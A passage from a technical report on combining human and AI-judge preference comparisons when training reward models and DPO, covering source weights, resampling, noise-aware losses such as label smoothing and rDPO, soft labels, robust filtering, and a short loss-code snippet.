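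Jain and colleagues also found that a scaling law, a formula fitted to a few training runs, predicts the test error at any weight fairly well. To apply this to preferences, a team would train models on human comparisons alone at several dataset sizes, do the same with AI comparisons, test every model on human comparisons, and fit a curve to each series. The two curves together would predict the best weight for any mixture. This would save runs for a team that plans many mixtures. For a single mixture, it is simpler to try several weights and compare them on held-out human data, which the paper found works nearly as well as knowing the best weight. The substitute data in its tests differed in content as well as in labels, and none of the tests used preference pairs, so the formula's accuracy for reward models is still unknown.

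### Multiplying the loss or sampling more often

A team can give human comparisons more weight either by scaling up their loss or by including human pairs in training batches more often. Both methods give the same gradient when averaged over the whole dataset, but they behave differently in training because it uses small random batches.

An, Ying and Zhu (2020) give the formulas in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Suppose a source makes up a fraction f of the data and we want its share to be s. If gradients are about equally large in both sources, sampling leaves the average squared size of a one-example gradient unchanged, while weighting multiplies it by the sum of s²/f over the sources. For equal shares in the running example, that factor is 0.25/0.29 + 0.25/0.71 = 1.21, which is harmless. For 1,000 human and 110,000 AI comparisons,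 it is 28, because each human pair moves the parameters 110 times as far as an AI pair.

Such large steps limit the learning rate. An and colleagues analysed a toy problem with two minima. The group that favours the better minimum supplies only 10% of the data. When the two target shares are almost equal, their stability condition implies that training can stay near the better minimum at learning rates up to about 2 with sampling, but only up to about 0.4 with weighting. In a simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, training with weighting left the better minimum within a few steps, while training with sampling stayed there. *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) recommends sampling for the same reason.

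A drawback of sampling is that it can repeat pairs many times. With equal shares, each human pair appears 1.7 times on average in a run of 155,000 draws, and each AI pair appears 0.7 times. With only 1,000 human comparisons and a run of 111,000 draws, each human pair would appear about 55 times, and the model could memorise it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, observed both effects in machine translation. They trained one model on 56 million English-Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 English-Romanian ones. The variance of gradient norms between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with sampling. Sampling converged faster, but both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training. In a similar experiment with French in place of Czech, the model trained with heavy oversampling overfitted Romanian before it had finished learning French. To avoid this,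 they oversample the small source heavily at first and later return to proportional sampling.

That schedule suits translation better than preference training. A biased AI judge's labels pull the model away from human preferences, and returning to proportional sampling would give those labels the most influence at the end of training. Translation doesn't have this problem, because Czech sentences don't teach the model incorrect Romanian. Stopping early is probably a safer way to protect against overfitting.

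Weighting also changes the effective learning rate. With w = 2.44 and the AI weight fixed at 1, the average weight is 1.42, so under plain gradient descent the effective learning rate is 42% higher than with pooling. Comparing the two would mix up the effect of the weight with the effect of the learning rate. Dividing both weights by 1.42 removes the problem, giving 1.72 for human pairs and 0.70 for AI pairs. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, largely cancels a constant factor, but it does not cancel the differences in average weight between batches with many human pairs and batches with few.

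For weights up to about 3 and sources of similar size, it hardly matters whether a team shows human pairs more often or multiplies their loss. When human pairs are very rare, combining the two methods works better than using either alone. To get a weight of 16, for example, a team can show each human pair four times as often and multiply its loss by 4.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, cast doubt on the whole approach. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class between 1/256 and 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relation between the weight and the network's answers. Models with different weights agreed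 on 82% of test images, about as often as models that differed only in their random starting point (78%). Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change this result.

The weight's effect fades during training because of the shape of the loss. For a pair that the model already fits well, the derivative is about w · e^(−m), where w is the weight and m is the margin in favour of the label. A weight of 2.76 therefore has the same effect as lowering m by log 2.76, or 1.02. That matters when margins are around 1. But a network that can fit every training label keeps increasing its margins, and once they reach 10 or 20, a shift of 1.02 is negligible. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this fading.

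Oversampling has the same limitation as weighting. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that an integer weight is equivalent to repeating the example that many times, and repetition does not move the boundary that training eventually reaches. Removing data does have a lasting effect, as Byrd and Lipton found, but it is wasteful. Cutting the AI source to 45,000 comparisons would leave the running example worth 41.8 with perfect human labels, which is less than the human comparisons are worth alone, and 33.4 with noisy human labels.

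Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss and propose a loss that falls like a power of the margin. If the tail is 1/m, where m is the margin, an example with weight w has a derivative of size w/m², so a weight of 4 doubles the margin however large the margins become. On image data, networks that fitted every training label were up to 9 percentage points more accurate with the weighted version of this loss than with weighted cross-entropy, the standard loss. The drawback in preference training is that the margin no longer has the Bradley-Terry interpretation as a log-odds.

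An easier option is to stop training before the network fits all the training data. Wang and colleagues found that early stopping helped with both losses they tested. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated their experiments and also found that weighting had a strong effect early in training that later faded. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) reproduces the early effect in a simplified mathematical model of a large network.

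A model can also have many parameters per example and still be unable to fit every label. *Thumb on the Scale* (Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar, 2025) studied this intermediate case by retraining only the last layer of a classifier. Weights still worked, but they had to be larger. For a rare class with 20% of the data and one parameter for every five examples, the paper's formula raises the weight that equalises the two classes' error rates from 4 to 7. Balancing classes is a different goal from combining label sources, so these numbers don't carry over, but the direction does, and a large model may need more than the calculated weight.

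This usually shouldn't worry someone training a reward model much, because these runs are short. In Byrd and Lipton's test with the language model BERT, the effect of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes over the data to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Driss and colleagues stopped training their reward models early, and their learned weights still clearly changed the results. Weights learned on a model with 0.5 billion parameters also helped when they trained models of up to 7 billion for a single pass. This is good evidence that weighting works in short runs, but these experiments used weights that differ from pair to pair, not one fixed weight per source.

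DPO over many passes is riskier. A team can check the training accuracy on each source. If the model fits nearly all labels, including those it should get wrong, the weights are probably losing their effect. A more direct check is to train one model with a weight of 1 and another with a weight of 8, then see whether they disagree more often than two models trained with the same weight but different random seeds.

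Pairs with both a human and an AI label are an exception. If the labels conflict, no model can fit both, and the loss on that pair is smallest when the margin favours the human label by log w, however long training lasts.

### Proportions set by hand, and a grid to try

Few public accounts describe hand-set weights between human and AI comparisons. More often, a team chooses which datasets to include and in what order to train on them. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) combined about 91,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, 19,600 human comparisons of answers to questions, and pairs built from GPT-4's scores for responses to 52,000 instructions. They compared training on all of this with training on the helpfulness and harmlessness data alone. They then fine-tuned the model on domain-specific comparisons they had built with ChatGPT. The order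 of the stages partly served as a weight, since the last data a model trains on tend to have a strong influence.

Hand-set proportions are better documented in pretraining. The multilingual model mT5 samples each language in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.3. Li and colleagues report that English has 2,733 times as much text as Swahili in mT5's data but only about 11 times the sampling share. In the running example, this rule gives human comparisons a 43% share, equivalent to a weight of 1.87. With 1,000 human and 110,000 AI comparisons, the share is 20% and the weight is 27. The rule does not account for label quality, so it is only a starting point.

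According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a common way to set weights for whole sources is to run experiments on small models and transfer the result to a large one. Using small models makes it practical to test a grid of weights. The table shows such a grid for the running example, again in thousands of error-free labels. The last column assumes a bias of 0.5 and no random flips, with v = 4,000 as before.

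| Human weight | Human share | Perfect human labels | Noisy human labels | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooling) | 29% | 46.5 | 50.5 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 45% | 58.2 | 49.6 | 38.2 |
| 4 | 62% | 58.2 | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| 8 | 77% | 53.5 | 31.9 | 59.0 |
| Human only | 100% | 45.0 | 22.1 | 45.0 |

Weights spaced by a factor of two are close enough together, because the values change slowly near their maximum. A weight of 2 does almost no harm if the errors are random, whatever the quality of the human labels. A weight of 8 is justified only if the judge is biased. The best weight for a biased judge grows with the number of AI comparisons, so the grid should extend to larger weights when there are far more of them than this.

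The team should rescale each pair of weights to average 1 over the dataset, keep everything else the same and compare the resulting models on held-out human comparisons. Accuracy is a safer measure than the Bradley-Terry loss, which can improve just because the scale of the margins changes. With perfect human labels, margins near a tie are 55% of their true size under pooling and 76% with a weight of 4. If two neighbouring weights differ in accuracy by no more than two random seeds do, the smaller weight is preferable because it makes the gradients less noisy.

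## Using a different noise rate for each source

A source weight can reduce the influence of a noisy source, but the fitted margins stay too small because the loss still treats every label as correct. Alternatively, the loss can include the flip rate ε, with separate values for human and AI comparisons. Three losses do this, and they differ most in how they handle labels that contradict the model's predictions.

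### The three losses

Let u = zh, the margin in the direction of the observed label. It is positive when the model's ranking matches the label and negative when it doesn't. The Bradley-Terry loss is ℓ(u) = −log σ(u), and the same pair with the opposite label has loss ℓ(−u). The two losses differ by u, so ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u, which simplifies the formulas below.

**Label smoothing** trains towards probability 1 − ε for the observed label instead of 1:

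smoothing = (1 − ε) · ℓ(u) + ε · ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + ε · u

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in a 2023 note. Its loss equals the ordinary DPO loss plus a penalty for fitting the label too strongly.

**The flip-aware likelihood** treats the observed label as the true preference passed through random flips. Either the true preference matches the label and no flip occurred, or it is the opposite and a flip did occur:

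flip-aware = −log [ (1 − ε) · σ(u) + ε · σ(−u) ]

Statisticians have used likelihoods of this kind for mislabelled yes-or-no data since the 1980s. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this loss for both reward models and DPO. Their version, −log[(e^u + a)/(e^u + 1)] with a = ε/(1 − ε), differs from the one above only by a constant. They call it the "unbiased" loss, though the name better fits an older and quite different loss.

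**The unbiased noise-corrected loss** comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*. It subtracts the loss for the opposite label instead of adding it:

unbiased = [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(u) − ε · ℓ(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(u) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · u

This noise-aware loss is called rDPO when it is used with DPO. rPPO uses the same loss to train a reward model, which then guides PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

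The three formulas are the same for reward models and DPO, which differ only in how they compute h. With two sources, a team uses ε_human for each human comparison and ε_AI for each AI comparison.

The name "unbiased" refers to the average over random flips. Write ℓ₊ for the ordinary loss on the correct label and ℓ₋ for the loss on the reversed one. The observed label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average of the corrected loss is

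{ (1 − ε) · [(1 − ε)ℓ₊ − εℓ₋] + ε · [(1 − ε)ℓ₋ − εℓ₊] } / (1 − 2ε)

The ℓ₋ terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ₊ / (1 − 2ε). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the average is ℓ₊.

The pair from the start of the report has a margin of 0.8 in favour of A. If A is the correct answer, the clean loss is 0.371. With ε = 0.319, the corrected loss is −0.334 if the label is A and 1.876 if it is B. Weighted by 0.681 and 0.319, these average to the clean loss of 0.371. The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of ℓ, so the same correction works for other preference losses, as Chowdhury and colleagues show for the hinge and squared losses.

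### How strongly each loss pushes

The table gives the push of one label, which is the negative derivative of its loss with respect to u. A positive push moves the margin towards the observed label. The flip rate is 0.319, the estimate for Gemini if the Arena labels were perfect. The last column shows the preference probability that each loss converges to when the true probability is 0.9.

| Loss | Push at u = −4 | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = +4 | Fitted probability |
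|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 | 0.645 |
| Label smoothing | 0.663 | 0.181 | −0.301 | 0.552 |
| Flip-aware | 0.020 | 0.181 | 0.009 | 0.900 |
| Unbiased | 1.863 | 1.381 | 0.899 | 0.900 |

The Bradley-Terry loss, as noted earlier, pushes hardest when the model contradicts the label, even if the label is a flip.

Label smoothing subtracts ε from this push at every margin. The push reaches zero at a margin of 0.76, where the model's probability for the label is 0.681. Above that margin, the loss reduces the margin, even on pairs where the label is right and everyone agrees with it. But label smoothing keeps two thirds of the push when the model gives the label a very low probability, and flipped labels do the most damage there.

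The flip-aware likelihood does the reverse. If the model gives B a high probability of being better but the label is A, a flip is the more likely explanation, so the label has almost no effect. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the largest gradient magnitude with respect to the margin, (1 − √a)/(1 + √a), which is 0.187 here and occurs at a margin of −0.38. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose two responses it scores about equally.

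The unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.881, to the ordinary push at every margin. The push is larger when the model disagrees with the label, whether or not the label is wrong, so the errors cancel only on average. At a margin of zero, for example, each label produces a push of 1.381, in the right direction for 68.1% of labels and the wrong direction for 31.9%. The average push is 0.500 in the right direction, the same as with clean labels.

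The last column follows from the same arithmetic. If 90% of error-free labels favour A, then 0.319 + 0.362 × 0.9 = 64.5% of the noisy labels do, and the Bradley-Terry loss fits that number. Label smoothing applies the flip rate a second time and fits 0.319 + 0.362 × 0.645 = 55.2%, so it repeats the shrinkage that a noise correction is supposed to remove. The true margin is 2.20, but the Bradley-Terry loss gives 0.60 and label smoothing gives 0.21.

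However, all four losses rank A above B. This is consistent with *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which found that reward models kept their accuracy until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, although the probabilities they gave to the better response drifted towards one half. With one source, random flips and plenty of data, a noise correction mostly restores the scale of the margins. That scale matters in DPO, but much less for a reward model that only has to rank responses.

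### What changes with two sources

With two sources, ε also determines how much each source counts, and so affects the ranking. Near a tie, the gradient from each label has magnitude (1 − 2ε)/2 under both smoothing and the flip-aware likelihood, so a human label counts (1 − 2ε_human)/(1 − 2ε_AI) times as much as an AI label. This ratio is exactly the best fixed weight under random flips, so a team that also weights the sources by it counts the noise twice.

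The unbiased loss errs in the other direction. Its gradient near a tie has magnitude 1/[2(1 − 2ε)], which grows with the noise rate. With one source, this factor only rescales the loss, as changing the learning rate would, but with two sources it gives the noisier one larger steps. Correcting this requires setting the human weight to the square of the best fixed weight.

The next table repeats the previous section's calculation for the running example of 45,000 human and 110,000 AI comparisons. Each entry is the number of error-free labels, in thousands, that would order near-ties equally well.

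| | Perfect human labels | Noisy human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rates (human, AI) | 0 and 0.319 | 0.15 and 0.241 |
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights (pooling) | 46.5 | 50.5 |
| Smoothing or flip-aware, equal weights | 59.4 | 51.5 |
| Smoothing or flip-aware, plus the fixed weight | 53.8 | 50.4 |
| Unbiased, equal weights | 27.2 | 47.8 |
| Unbiased, plus the squared weight | 59.4 | 51.5 |

If the human labels are perfect, the unbiased loss without a source weight makes the mixture equivalent to 27,200 labels, which is less than the 45,000 human comparisons alone provide. A squared weight of 7.6 corrects this. If the human labels are noisy, the weight is 1.8 and the choice hardly matters, because the two sources are then of similar quality.

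Each source's unbiased loss needs a multiplier of (1 − 2ε)² to get the best result. Leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε is not enough, because the numerator alone has a gradient of magnitude one half near a tie, whatever ε is, so it orders near-ties exactly as pooling does.

Wang and colleagues offer a second version of their loss, multiplied by a constant so that its largest push is always 1 and the learning rate doesn't need retuning. With a separate ε per source, this constant acts as a source weight and gives the noisier source more weight. For perfect human labels and a judge with ε = 0.319, it multiplies the AI loss by 5.3 and lowers the value of the mixture to about 33,000 labels. Using the same constant for both sources avoids the problem.

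A source weight is still necessary when the judge has a systematic bias. The earlier formula for this weight multiplied a flip factor by a bias factor. Smoothing and the flip-aware likelihood already supply the flip factor, so only the bias factor remains. With noisy human labels, the bias factor is 1.3 for a bias of 0.2 and 2.8 for a bias of 0.5.

Unlike a fixed weight, the flip-aware likelihood discounts AI labels most where they are most likely to be flips, while leaving them useful on close pairs. When the model strongly contradicts a label, with u = −4, the gradient magnitude is 0.982 for a perfect human label and 0.020 for an AI label, a ratio of 50. At u = 0 the ratio is only 2.8. Under smoothing, the ratio at u = −4 is 1.5.

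This is a drawback if training starts from a model that is confidently wrong. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but the model's margin for A is −4. Averaged over noisy AI labels, the gradient pushing the margin up is 0.009 under the flip-aware likelihood, compared with 0.627 under the Bradley-Terry loss. This is rarely a problem at the start of DPO, because the model is identical to its reference and every margin is zero. It could be a problem for a team that trains on AI comparisons first and then tries to correct the result with a flip-aware loss.

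### Getting the noise rate wrong

The agreement rates give only a range for each flip rate, so a team will usually be using a value that is somewhat off. If the share of labels favouring A is q, both the flip-aware and the unbiased loss aim for a probability of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the assumed rate. Suppose the judge's true flip rate is 0.241 but the team assumes that its human labels are perfect and uses 0.319. A pair with a true preference of 0.9 then has q = 0.707, and the formula gives 1.07. No margin produces a probability above 1, so with AI labels alone the margin grows without limit. This happens to every pair on which more than about 85% of people agree.

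Human comparisons of the same kind of pair limit the margin, but not enough. If they also have a flip rate of 0.15 and the team ignores it, the unbiased loss with equal weights settles at a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9. The model still orders the pair correctly but is far too confident.

Wang and colleagues describe this insensitivity to overestimates as an advantage. They prove that their loss still has the correct optimum when the data are cleaner than assumed, so they recommend setting ε high enough to cover the possible noise. The proof assumes that the true preference for every pair is certain, in which case an infinite margin is correct. When people disagree, a high ε turns an 85:15 preference into a unanimous one, so starting at the low end of the estimated range is safer.

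Underestimating the noise rate does less harm. With an assumed rate of 0.13, the same pair gets a fitted probability of 0.78, which is still better than the 0.707 from the Bradley-Terry loss. Smoothing can't diverge, because its fitted probability always lies between ε and 1 − ε.

Noise rates from other datasets are a poor substitute for measuring one's own. Wang and colleagues cite 20% to 40% as usual for real preference data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) counts 1,702 noisy pairs among the 118,251 (1.44%) in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with both human and AI labels. Such a large difference probably reflects different definitions of noise.

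The unbiased loss has another weakness, even when ε is correct. For large u it falls along a straight line with slope −ε/(1 − 2ε), so it has no lower bound. With unlimited data, pairs with opposite labels cancel each other and the average loss has a minimum. But a training set usually contains each pair once, with one label, so a network that can memorise individual pairs can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, including those on flipped labels. In DPO, the log-probability of the preferred response can't exceed zero, so beyond some point the margin can grow only if the other response becomes less likely.

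The guarantees in Chowdhury and colleagues' paper exclude this by assuming that the model's outputs and parameters stay within fixed limits. In practice, early stopping or a penalty on large margins has to prevent it. The noise in the loss also grows with the margin. For a fixed pair, the flips give the loss a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε))/(1 − 2ε) times the margin, or 1.3 times the margin at ε = 0.319 and 0.5 times at ε = 0.15.

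### The first experiments with rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their loss on two tasks, using models that are small by today's standards. In the first task, GPT-2 Large was given the first 20 tokens of an IMDb film review and had to continue it as a positive review. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They generated four continuations per prompt, formed all six pairs and kept those whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, which gave 10,000 training pairs. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random.

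After 1,000 training steps, rDPO had an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels was erratic, falling to 0.72 at step 400 before recovering to 0.88 by the end. Label smoothing made DPO worse, with cDPO reaching 0.83. Smoothing helped with a separate reward model and PPO, where the ordinary loss scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the unbiased loss 0.94.

The second task used Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, where the true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 with rDPO. They found that 0.1 gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs and used it for cDPO as well. They then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the preferred responses in the dataset.

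| Model and judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, judged by Llama 2 13B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, judged by GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

These results show that the correction can work when label flips are random and frequent. The IMDb test was close to ideal for it, because the flips were artificial, their rate was known, and the pairs that were hardest to call had been removed. Both tasks used a single ε for the whole dataset, so neither tests the correction when one source is noisier than another.

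The paper's theory does agree with the earlier result that each label is worth (1 − 2ε)² of an error-free one. It shows that rDPO needs at most about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels, which is 7.6 times as many at ε = 0.319.

### Newer tests

Two papers from 2026 compare the losses on more recent models. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They ran each method with the original labels and with a further 20% or 40% flipped. To test a reward model, they had a language model write 20 responses, picked the one the reward model scored highest, and asked GPT-5 whether it was better than the language model's default response. They tuned the settings of every method.

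In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. They used a reward model to compare the results with DPO trained on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means a method did as well as DPO without the added noise.

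The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the flip rates (and, for Wang and colleagues, over both datasets). Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Ordinary loss | Smoothing | Unbiased | Flip-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reward model, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.7 | 79.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, reward model, Qwen 3 1.7B | 63.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
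| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Llama 3.2 3B | 71.4 | 70.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, DPO, Qwen 3 1.7B | 65.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| Luo and colleagues, DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 | not tested |

Smoothing did worse than the ordinary loss in all three DPO rows, as it had in 2024. For reward models, neither smoothing nor the unbiased loss made much difference. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a single ε. Picking the best of 20 responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them, and these two losses barely change the ranking. DPO also depends on the scale of the margins, which smoothing shrinks and the unbiased loss restores.

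It also suggests that part of the large DPO gains may come from moving the model further from its starting point. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss and no noise rate, scored 81.8 on the Llama model, ten points above DPO. The comparison would be more convincing if DPO had been run at a range of learning rates and values of β until it moved the model equally far.

The flip-aware likelihood was best in every row that includes it. On larger, 8-billion-parameter models trained on UltraFeedback, it again beat the ordinary reward-model loss, by 72.5 to 68.9 with Llama and 64.6 to 54.3 with Qwen. The unbiased loss was less dependable, scoring below the ordinary loss with Llama (63.6) and above it with Qwen (63.9).

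Luo and colleagues ran simulations, which help to separate ranking from scale because the true parameters are known. They fitted a linear preference model to labels with 10% to 40% random flips, then measured the total error in the parameters and the angle between the fitted and true parameters. The angle ignores scale and so reflects ranking. The unbiased loss reduced the total error from 0.632 with the ordinary loss to 0.406, but the angle was 0.383 with both. The flip-aware likelihood did slightly better, with a total error of 0.385 and an angle of 0.374.

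The results changed when only clear-cut pairs, those with a true margin of at least 3.5, had their labels flipped. The angle error was 0.150 for the ordinary loss and 0.147 for the unbiased loss, but 0.093 for the flip-aware likelihood, close to the 0.078 of a fit to correct labels. The flip-aware likelihood suits these errors because its gradient is near zero on labels that the model strongly contradicts. An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error, and a judge that misreads an answer may too.

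The corrections also increased the total error when no labels were flipped, from 0.162 with the ordinary loss to 0.311 with the flip-aware likelihood and 0.445 with the unbiased loss. When the flips depended on a feature of the responses, every method had an angle error between 0.566 and 0.592, so errors that depend on content need a different kind of correction.

All these tests use one ε for the whole dataset. There seems to be no published experiment with separate flip rates for human and AI comparisons in any of the three losses, although the literature on noisy preferences is large enough that one could exist. The case for separate rates therefore rests on the mathematics and on single-source tests. The nearest precedent is Crowd-BT, a 2013 method for ranking items from crowdworkers' comparisons. Luo and colleagues note that it is the flip-aware likelihood with one reliability parameter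 per annotator. Treating people as one annotator and the AI judge as another gives the two-source version.

Results labeled "rDPO" may come from a different loss, so the formula is worth checking before comparing them. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prints the label-smoothing formula but calls it rDPO. Its "rDPO" averaged 42.0 against DPO's 40.7 with Llama 3 8B, and 20.3 against 19.9 with Mistral 7B. The paper's formulas suggest that these are results for smoothing, though the code may have computed something else. The quickest way to tell the two losses apart is to check the sign in front of the opposite label's loss, which is plus for smoothing and minus for rDPO.

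### Soft labels from the AI judge

An AI judge can supply a probability instead of a verdict. If it gives A a probability of s, the loss becomes

−s · log σ(h) − (1 − s) · log σ(−h)

and its push on h is s − σ(h). Training stops where the fitted probability equals the average s for that kind of pair. Label smoothing is the special case in which s is always 1 − ε or ε, however close the pair is. A real soft label can be near one half for a close pair and near 1 for a clear one.

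*Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's method of training on AI judgements guided by written principles. Its preference model learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and 183,000 AI comparisons of harmlessness. For each AI comparison, the judge chose between two options, and the probabilities it gave them became the labels. These labels worked much better than ones that recorded only the judge's choice.

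When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, however, its reasoning had already settled on one side, so its probabilities were nearly 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to 20–80%, which helped slightly, and to 40–60%, which helped more. If the judge's probabilities are always 0 or 1, a 40–60% limit is the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.4. If the human labels stayed at 0 and 1, as is usual, the paper in effect used ε_human = 0 and ε_AI = 0.4, which near a tie gives an AI label one fifth of the influence of a human one. This is the closest the paper comes to testing separate noise rates, but the two sources covered different kinds of prompts and the limit was meant to reduce overconfidence.

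A judge's probabilities and the vote shares from repeated verdicts both need the calibration against human labels described earlier, after which they are easy to combine with human comparisons. If the team calibrates against single human votes, s includes the human flips, so a pair with a true preference of 0.9 and a human flip rate of 0.15 should get s = 0.78. When a model is trained on the human labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, its predicted preference also converges to 0.78. Both sources therefore have the same target, and neither needs a noise rate. If the team instead corrects the human labels for flips, it has to correct the soft labels in the same way: (0.78 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.9.

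### Losses that need no noise rate

Several methods use the model's own predictions, instead of ε, to determine which labels to trust. *PORT* (2026) groups the robust variants of DPO by whether they smooth labels, filter out pairs or reweight pairs.

ROPO, from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combines a robust loss with filtering. Its push on a label with margin u is

4α/(1 + α)² · σ(−u) · (1 + α · σ(u))

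where α ≥ 1 sets how cautious it is. With α = 14, for instance, the push is 0.31 at u = −4, 1.00 at u = 0 and 0.07 at u = +4. The shape resembles that of the flip-aware likelihood, except that the push on a strongly contradicted label levels off at 0.25 and never vanishes. Between rounds of training, ROPO drops the pairs with the largest losses. Liang and colleagues report that even 40% artificial flips lowered its win rate by no more than 4%.

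ROPO doesn't need a flip rate, but the user has to choose what share of the pairs to drop, which is similar to guessing the flip rate. The filtering also works poorly on close pairs. Liang and colleagues show that if 60% of people prefer the better response and 30% of labels are flips, DPO's predictions must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the losses reliably separate clean labels from flipped ones.

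When the AI judge is biased, filtering a mixed dataset by loss can remove correct labels. In the example from the first section, people preferred the short, correct answer A, the judge preferred B, and pooling the comparisons gave A a margin of −0.64 over B. A human label for A has a loss of 1.06 and an AI label for B has a loss of 0.42, so the filter would drop the human label first. A team that filters by loss should filter only the AI comparisons, and preferably compute the losses with a model trained on human comparisons.

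Trimming can also be done without using the labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) defends against someone who flips labels on purpose. For any margin, flipping a label changes the derivative of the loss by exactly 1, so the damage to the parameters depends only on how different the two responses are in the model's features. The method ranks the pairs by that difference and removes the K highest, where K is an upper bound on the number of flips. A softer version gives those pairs less weight.

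That makes sense against an attacker, who would pick the most damaging pairs. It suits a noisy judge less well, because random flips don't concentrate on pairs with very different responses, and those pairs are also the most informative. With ε = 0.319, K would be about 35,000 of the 110,000 AI comparisons, and most of those would be correctly labelled.

Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each comparison a reliability between 0 and 1 and estimates it together with the model. Pairs whose label matches the model's ranking keep a reliability of 1. Pairs whose label conflicts with it get less weight, and the method can reverse the label if the conflict is strong enough. In the test described above, RW-DPO's win rate was between 53% and 55% at every flip rate, well above rDPO's and about the same as that of PLC-DPO, another recent pair-by-pair method.

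It achieved this even though it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels. It also flagged 11–13% of the correct ones, and at best half of its flags were right. Luo and colleagues prove that with one label per pair, and even odds beforehand that it is a flip, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|h|), even if the true margin h is known. That is 2% for a margin of 4 and 27% for a margin of 1. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead predicts a flip probability for each pair from its content, which already goes beyond assuming random noise.

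### Software

TRL, the open-source training library from Hugging Face, included two of the three losses for DPO in its 2025 releases. The `label_smoothing` setting holds ε and gives cDPO with the default loss or rDPO with the loss type `robust`. In those releases the setting was a single number for the whole run, so using separate rates for human and AI comparisons required a custom loss. Newer releases may differ, so a team should check whether the loss reads ε from the configuration or from the data.

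Writing the custom loss is easy. The data loader has to pass an ε along with each pair, and the trainer then computes one of these lines, where `u` and `eps` hold one value per comparison:

```
plain      = softplus(-u)
smoothing  = plain + eps * u
unbiased   = plain - eps / (1 - 2 * eps) * u
flip_aware = -log(eps + (1 - 2 * eps) * sigmoid(u))
```

If ε is zero for the human comparisons, the last line can fail numerically at very negative margins, and the first line should replace it for those pairs. The unbiased loss also needs the squared source weight. One test is to feed in margins of −4, 0 and +4 with ε = 0.319 and compare the gradients with the table of pushes above. The gradients should have the opposite sign to the pushes, and the rDPO gradient at +4 should be −0.899. If it is +0.301, the code is computing label smoothing.

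## Correcting AI labels with human labels

A source weight and a flip rate both treat all AI labels alike, so neither can remove an error that depends on what the responses contain. In the earlier example, people favour the short, correct answer A with probability 0.7 and the judge favours it with probability 0.2. As long as the AI labels have any weight, the fitted probability stays between 0.2 and 0.7. A flip rate makes the error on this pair worse, because the flip-aware and unbiased losses move the fitted probability away from one half. With ε = 0.1, the judge's 0.2 becomes 0.125.

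If some pairs have both a human and an AI label, a team can instead measure how much the judge's errors change the loss and subtract that amount.

### The corrected loss

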